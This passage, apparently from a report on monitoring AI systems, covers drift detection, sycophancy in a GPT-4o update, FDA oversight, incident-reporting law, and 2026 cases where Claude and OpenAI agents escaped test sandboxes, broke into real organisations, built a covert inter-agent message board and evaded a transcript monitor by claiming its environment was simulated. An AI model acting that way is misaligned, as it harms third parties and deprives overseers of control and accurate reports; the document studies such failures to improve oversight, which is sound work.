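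Known-answer tests avoid some of these problems. Staff regularly send the live system the same set of cases with known answers. If the score falls, the system must have changed, because the cases are the same. But the tests may miss problems in cases unlike the test set, and somebody has to keep the answers up to date. The benefits program would pass all its tests in January if the answer key still used the old income limit.

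None of these methods detects an error that was there from the start. If a system wrongly refuses 13 percent of requests in its first week, and staff use that week as the baseline, the chart will stay at zero as long as the rate stays at 13 percent. To prevent this, an institution can audit a random sample at launch and set the target by how accurate the system should be.

Updating the baseline too readily causes a similar problem. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month and staff reset the target every month to match. The chart will probably trigger no alarm all year, even though the error rate climbs from 2.0 to 3.2 percent.

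### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard it can be to detect a change in a chatbot's error rate. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

The longest-lasting problem began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

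The other two faults came from updates in late August. One occasionally inserted wrong characters, such as Thai script in the middle of an English answer, or obvious mistakes in code. The other affected how a model chooses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had accidentally hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

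Users noticed the decline first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

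The small share of affected requests helps explain the failure. Suppose Claude normally answers 80 percent of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone could move the score by about 2.5 points either way. If 0.8 percent of requests reach the wrong servers and half of the correct answers there become wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.3 points. At 16 percent, it would fall by more than 6 points, which would be easy to see, but only if somebody ran the test on the live system at that hour. The test figures are invented because Anthropic published the share of affected requests but not how many answers the routing fault made wrong.

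The fault was much more noticeable to users than the 0.8 percent figure suggests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people received repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. A chart of the share of users with repeated problems might have revealed more than an average over all requests. Separate charts for each group of servers might also have revealed more, because good answers from other servers would not have diluted the poor ones.

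Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on all platforms two weeks later. It removed the cause of the wrong characters eight days after they first appeared. It reversed the token selection update for the Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September, but did not reverse it for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the same fault.

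The company has since added tests for unexpected characters before new software goes live and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. This matters because a test that reaches a correctly configured server can't detect that users' requests are going to the wrong one.

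Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the programming tool worse for some users. On 4 March 2026, the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long delays made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disliked the change, and the company reversed it after 34 days. On 26 March, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions cleared it at every turn instead, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The company fixed this after 15 days. On 16 April, the company told the model to write shorter replies. This made it worse at coding, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

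Again, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first. Two unrelated experiments had made the March fault hard for staff to reproduce. The instruction to keep replies shorter had passed several weeks of testing, and only a later, broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more widely, and introduce risky changes gradually. It credited users' detailed reports with making the repairs possible.

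### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's measurements were misleading when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

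Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company had also given the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results.

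The A/B test could not easily have found this problem, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the new version. It thinks this probably pushed the model toward agreeing with people, and that other changes that had each looked beneficial alone also contributed. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. A measure used to train a system is a poor way to monitor it, since the system may have learned to score well on it by doing something undesirable.

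A CUSUM chart of negative ratings would have missed this too, because it only adds up increases. Monitoring teams can run a second chart that adds up decreases and treat an unexpected improvement as a reason to investigate. This might have prompted somebody to read the conversations that received good ratings.

OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days from the start of the release, and full removal about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people were exposed in that time.

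The company responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would formally consider problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also considered letting volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI probably found its problem faster than Anthropic because the update changed the model for everyone at once and in an obvious way, while the Claude faults initially affected few requests. A CUSUM chart also reaches its limit sooner after a large change than after a small one.

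In both cases, users' reports were more useful than the companies' metrics. This is weak evidence against systematic monitoring, because companies have little reason to publish a long account of a fault that their monitoring caught before users noticed, so published cases are likely to overrepresent monitoring failures. Users can also compare today's answers with last week's, which an applicant who receives a single decision from a bank or benefits office can't do.

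### Monitoring AI in medical devices

Monitoring matters even more in medicine, where patients usually can't tell that a program has misread a scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools for diagnosis and treatment as medical devices. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers and others evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change. Patients, equipment, working practices and clinical guidelines can all change after approval.

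The FDA has so far mostly made recommendations and asked questions. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in March 2026. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the guidance's main idea is that manufacturers should include long-term monitoring plans when they apply for approval, then actively look for changes in the device or its use that could affect its performance.

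The FDA then issued the request for comment in September 2025. It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others which measures they used, how they combined expert review with automated monitoring, what triggered a closer look, and how they responded when performance fell. It was particularly interested in methods already running at scale in clinics and supported by evidence from real use.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can give varied answers to open-ended questions. The paper suggests three ways to monitor these devices, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers could periodically repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of outputs, and watch for drift or declining performance. The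 benchmark tests could serve as known-answer tests, and the clinicians' reviews would be small random audits if they drew their samples at random.

The paper also discusses whether the agency could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Patients could get useful devices sooner, but they would depend more on that monitoring to catch problems. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the ideas for monitoring after approval may require new legal powers.

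The current quality rules may also fit these devices badly. Lenz explains that manufacturers have to verify a released device again when they change its design, but generative AI may drift without a design change. Many of these devices also depend on another company's model. If that company updates its model or misroutes requests, as Anthropic did, the device may change although its manufacturer has done nothing. The discussion paper asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, which can be difficult. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, through which other businesses can use Claude. At that rate, a device maker using the service would have needed almost 1,700 test requests to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the fault at least once.

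Another open question is who should do the monitoring. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 40 scans a day, and 5 percent of the patients have the disease it looks for, which makes about 60 patients a month. If the program's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the number of missed cases rises from about 6 to 12 a month. Chance alone sometimes produces 10 even when the detection rate hasn't changed, so the hospital may need several weeks to be confident of a problem, even if it soon learns every patient's true diagnosis. A manufacturer with data from 50 such hospitals would see missed cases double from 10 to 20 a day and could raise an alarm within days. But if the problem affected only one hospital, perhaps because of a new scanner, its 6 extra cases would be hard to detect among the 300 that the manufacturer expects every month. The hospital and the manufacturer would therefore both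 have to monitor the program and share their data.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent the agency hundreds of comments on the discussion paper. The discussion paper is not binding. The 2025 request cites no detection rate or false alarm rate for any monitoring method, and the agency would need such figures to judge how much pre-approval uncertainty a monitoring plan can offset.

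## Searching past records for errors nobody reported

A monitor can detect changes only in what it already measures. A later review of past records can still find an error that everyone missed at the time, if the institution kept a record of what its system did. In July 2026 Anthropic used such a review to discover that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, at least two of which had not noticed.

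### From a trigger to a notification

Something has to prompt the review, such as a scheduled date, an alert or news of a problem at another institution. The reviewers list the available records and choose which to search. They also have to describe the error in terms they can search for, because searching for "mistakes" wouldn't find it. For example, a bank that suspects its system misread a form would search for every application that used that form.

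There are usually too many records to read, so a fast filter picks out suspicious ones for people or a model to read. Someone then checks each apparent error against the full record and works out who was harmed, and the institution tells those people.

Errors can escape at every stage:

*share of past errors found = share with surviving records × share of those searched × share the filter picks out × share the readers recognise*

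Suppose an institution still has records of 90 percent of its errors and searches 80 percent of those records. The filter picks out 95 percent of the errors in the records it scans, and readers recognise 90 percent of those. The review finds about 62 percent of all errors. Perfect readers would raise this to 68 percent, while searching all surviving records would raise it to 77 percent.

### Anthropic's search of its test records

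On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched for cases where Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had kept transcripts of Claude's written reasoning and actions in these tests.

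Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have been online. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six were runs of the same test and affected the same company. The earliest dated from April.

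A human mistake allowed the AI models to take harmful actions. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, misunderstood each other, so the machines had internet access even though the instructions told Claude that they did not. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

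Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations on Monday 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had detected anything, so complaints could not have exposed these incidents. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, the transcripts might have stayed unread for much longer.

A random audit would have been a poor way to find these runs. With only six among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any. Auditors would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A targeted search works better because a model that reaches the internet leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a computer can search for.

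### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic later explained that its July search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. It had relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The corrected total is seven runs in four incidents, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

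No reviewer could have recognised this incident in July, because its transcript was not among those being reviewed. Anthropic therefore widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking and records of how it trained its models. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

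Checking whether a search finds known incidents again is a sensible test, but four incidents is a small sample. A scan that detected only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, if each detection were independent. As with OpenAI's replay of past failures, the test also doesn't show how well the scan would find unfamiliar incidents.

A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning written in them. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that checks finished transcripts would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their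 results, it flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A model could review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, then send a person anything it flags in either reading. This would produce more false alarms, but they would not delay any live work.

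It took about a day to confirm that Claude had attacked real systems, and weeks to explain why. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. It later withdrew its strong claims about what Claude believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. The researchers needed a complete transcript for this experiment. A log that recorded only "package published" would have revealed the incident, but they could not have replayed it from that.

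### How long to keep records, and what to put in them

How long an organisation keeps its records (log retention) limits how far back a review can go. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, its search on 23 July could have reached back only to 24 April. It would have missed the January incident and possibly the earliest of the others.

An organisation also has to keep its records long enough to review them. If it reviews them every three months but deletes them after 30 days, about two thirds will be gone before anyone looks. It needs to keep them for at least the interval between reviews plus the time the search takes, and longer if it wants to investigate problems it discovers late.

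The records also have to describe what the system did, which may differ from what its operators intended. Anthropic wrote in its test instructions that Claude had no internet access. A search limited to tests that officially allowed internet access would therefore have missed every incident.

Records can hold private information and may leak, so keeping all of them forever isn't clearly the right choice. This is less of a problem for records of tests and training, which the two companies' reviews mainly covered, than for customers' conversations. When Anthropic's engineers investigated a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in 2025, the company's privacy rules limited what they could read. One compromise is to keep a short log of actions for years and the full text for months. Reviewers could then still find an old payment or deletion, though they might not be able to tell whether it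 was a mistake.

Even a complete log is of limited use if it doesn't show which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same password-like credentials for Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software, so a log entry under those credentials could not identify which agent had acted. According to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Such a history would be much easier to reconstruct if each agent had its own credentials, linked in the log to its task and to the person who started it.

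Victims have even less information. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and recognised that an autonomous AI agent was behind it. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward.

### How OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI found out in July, but some of its staff had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a summary, and the accompanying technical report adds detail. During training in mid-May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board. The table shows what happened next and how the company responded.

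| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the board and got around a block on internet access | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity made Artifactory crash | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline and preserved its storage |
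| 7–8 July | Agents built a new message board | The company had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody detected it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
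| 20–21 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and then the public |

The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack ended. It concerned OpenAI's own network, and nobody yet suspected a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. Each company needed the other's records to be reasonably sure they were investigating the same event.

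People noticed the early signals, but this did not lead to action. A team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff identified it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights the June decision to let the test continue.

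OpenAI has not fully explained why the information went no further. It is still reviewing its procedures, and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One possible explanation is that researchers saw odd behaviour by a model in training, while security staff saw a software fault. Either could look minor alone, but together they showed that agents could get online and teach one another how to do it.

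A short look-back review on 5 July might have connected them. The responders knew that someone had taken control of Artifactory, and they could have searched its history to find when the activity began and asked who else had seen it. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and tests resumed two days later. When the company rebuilt Artifactory, it also wiped the message board. Fortunately, it had preserved the storage first, since a repair can otherwise destroy evidence that a later review needs.

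After the attack, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitors, then used them to search millions of records of past training and tests. It found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The trend was therefore already in the company's records before the attack, but earlier monitoring had not led anyone to act on it.

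Outside investigators had less freedom to search earlier records. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. METR (2026) states that OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and that almost all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sightings in late May, which made it harder for the investigators to find out why nobody had acted on them. Anthropic's later agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and gives METR access to employees.

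### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's search of its records also found that in June 2026 one of its agents had got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. It viewed aggregate statistics and file names that were not meant for the public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

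Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security reports from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check.

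The delay was 83 days when both dates are given in the same country's time. About 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the access, and the other 29 before it told the agency. Reports usually give the delay as 84 days, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) does, because they combine an American date for the access with an Australian date for the email.

A better search could have shortened only the first of these delays. OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a full account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Checking first helps avoid false alarms, which waste the recipient's time and may damage its trust in later warnings. But OpenAI's email described a weakness in the agency's server, which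 other people could have exploited in the meantime. An early message marked as unconfirmed would have let the agency start its own checks. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had attacked, although its understanding of the incidents later changed considerably.

The choice of recipient mattered too. Services Australia's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the main national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email. Whatever the law required, a phone call to a named security officer would probably have been quicker than an email to a general inbox.

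This search, like Anthropic's, followed a scandal. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack. If that attack had failed, or if nobody had traced it to OpenAI, the Australian government might still not know about the access in June.

### How hospitals search patients' charts

Hospitals can search their records for errors without waiting for a scandal. In this case, doctors and nurses make the decisions under review, not AI systems. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed a method called the Global Trigger Tool. It gives reviewers about 50 warning signs, or triggers, to look for, such as a dose of a drug that reverses an opioid overdose or an unplanned second operation.

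In the standard version, a hospital draws ten charts at random every two weeks. Two reviewers, often nurses, independently spend up to 20 minutes on each chart looking for triggers. A trigger doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because a patient given the overdose drug may have arrived already poisoned. So the reviewers read the surrounding notes to see whether the hospital's care harmed the patient, and a doctor confirms their conclusion.

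In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared this method with two others on the same 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 cases of harm. The trigger tool found 354 of them (about 90 percent), an automated check of administrative data found 35 (about 9 percent), and voluntary reports by staff found 4 (about 1 percent).

These shares are probably too high for every method, since nobody could count harm that all three missed. Not all harm comes from error either, because a correctly chosen drug can have side effects. The study covered only three hospitals, but the main difference it found was large. Staff who worked with the patients every day reported almost none of the harm that outside reviewers later found in the charts.

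Larger government reviews found a smaller gap. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems had missed 86 percent of the harm that reviewers identified among Medicare patients. In 2025 the same office reported that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm to patients treated in October 2018. The two reviews may have counted captured events differently, so hospitals may have improved less than these figures suggest.

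In many of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm, or did not normally record such events. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the message board in June but did not think it was a reason to stop the test. A written list of triggers helps because reviewers don't have to decide from scratch whether something looks serious enough to investigate.

### Fixed schedules or scandals

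When a scandal prompts a search, reviewers know what to look for and managers are more willing to pay for it. Searches can be expensive. METR spent an estimated $400,000 on AI models in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone. Few companies would spend that much every month on the chance of finding errors.

The disadvantage is delay. With a review every three months, the time between an error and the start of the next search is about six weeks on average and three months at most. Without a schedule, the delay can be indefinite. Anthropic's incident in January shows why this matters. The model reached the internet by the same open path that the research model later used, and all four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. If a review at the end of March had found the January transcript, Anthropic might have closed the path and checked the partner's other tests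 before the next incident in April.

That assumes reviewers in March would have known to look for internet access, and they might not have, since the tests were supposed to be sealed off. But checking the logs of a supposedly offline machine for web addresses doesn't require much foresight, and Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also says that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

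Reviews that follow a scandal also tend to look for repeats of it. Anthropic first searched for models that had got online from sealed tests, as OpenAI's models had. That search would not have found a model that invented its results while staying offline. OpenAI later searched more broadly for misaligned activity, meaning any behaviour that went against what the company intended. This probably helped it find the Medicare access, which happened during a research task, not a hacking test.

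Irregular searches also make it hard to measure progress. A hospital that reviews ten random charts every two weeks covers about 260 a year and can compare this year's rate of harm with last year's. A company that searches only after bad news can't easily tell whether known incidents rose because its models are behaving worse or because it is searching harder.

An organisation can combine the two approaches by reading a small random sample of its records every month for anything that looks wrong and searching all new records for a list of known warning signs. After an incident anywhere in the industry, the organisation can add the new sign to the list and search its older records for it. The monthly sample can reveal frequent errors that nobody thought to put on the list.

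A schedule also helps with incentives. A company can avoid finding something embarrassing in its own records by not searching them. But if it has announced that it will publish the results every quarter, even when it finds nothing, outsiders will at least notice if a report is missing.

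## Legal duties to report incidents

A company that finds a serious error in its own records can keep quiet unless a law requires it to report the error. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) as of July 2025. California's duty took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

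### The parts of a reporting duty

A law that requires incident reporting has to specify who must report, which events count, what the company has to know before the reporting period begins, who receives the report and what happens afterwards. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as programs that screen job applicants, addresses all five.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any "serious incident" to the national authorities that supervise products on the market (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The time limit for reporting starts once the provider knows of the event and has established that its system probably caused it. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider may send an incomplete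 report first and the rest later, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

An event can go unreported because of any of these parts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If a law doesn't make clear whether the developer or the tester has to report, each may leave it to the other.

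The most important limit is in the third part. Most duties begin when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they spread knowledge of errors that somebody has already detected. The delay before an authority hears of an incident has three components:

*time until the authority knows = time to notice the event + time to recognise that it counts + time to send the report*

A reporting deadline usually limits only the last part of the delay. In the Medicare portal case, 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the access. A 15-day deadline starting then would have cut the total delay to 69 days, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut it to 57.

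One company's incident report can help other companies detect their own incidents. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator that receives a report can prompt other companies to do similar searches.

### Four sets of rules

The table compares the main rules for AI developers.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
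|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
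| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models that have signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | Voluntary, but supports a legal duty enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
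| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Same definition as California | 72 hours after learning of the incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

The EU amendments of July 2026 kept Article 73 but left it with little practical effect for now. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 for standalone uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards. A company whose hiring program makes a serious mistake today therefore probably does not have to report it under Article 73.

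Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but the code of practice does. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

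DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that companies have widely complained about this.

California's definition is narrower than its name suggests. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four categories. Three require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury
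- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is the only kind that can apply before anyone is hurt. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

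These laws therefore leave out most errors. If a model wrongly refused a thousand loans, California would not require a report. The EU might require one once Article 73 takes effect in practice, if the refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although many people would expect such laws to cover it. Nobody had died or been injured, so probably only the fourth category could have applied. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill. The new laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent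 has yet clearly met that definition.

European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies were legally required to notify the Commission.

Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may fall outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

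A definition based on harm could miss a similar event. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server, looks at some files and leaves without damaging anything. An authority would struggle to call this serious harm to property, even though the intrusion shows that the developer's safeguards failed and the next agent to get through might do far worse. The access to the Australian portal was much like this.

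The other dispute is whether the Act covers incidents that occur during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that it covers the 2026 incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. If the sceptics are right, developers would have no duty to report what their newest and least understood models do before those models reach the market.

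Reporting duties may also be poorly suited to incidents that involve many agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident on one occasion. It cites fuel prices in Germany, which rose when sellers' pricing programs reacted to one another without any explicit agreement. Each program might have worked as intended, so no provider would have seen an incident to report. The guidance concerns high-risk systems, but an authority investigating the Hugging Face case would face the same difficulty.

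The notifications at least gave the AI Office a basis for further questions. The Office decided that the two companies had not volunteered enough information and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. If the information is still inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By mid-October 2026, the Office had not found any breach of the Act.

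### Seventeen thousand posts on a forgotten wiki

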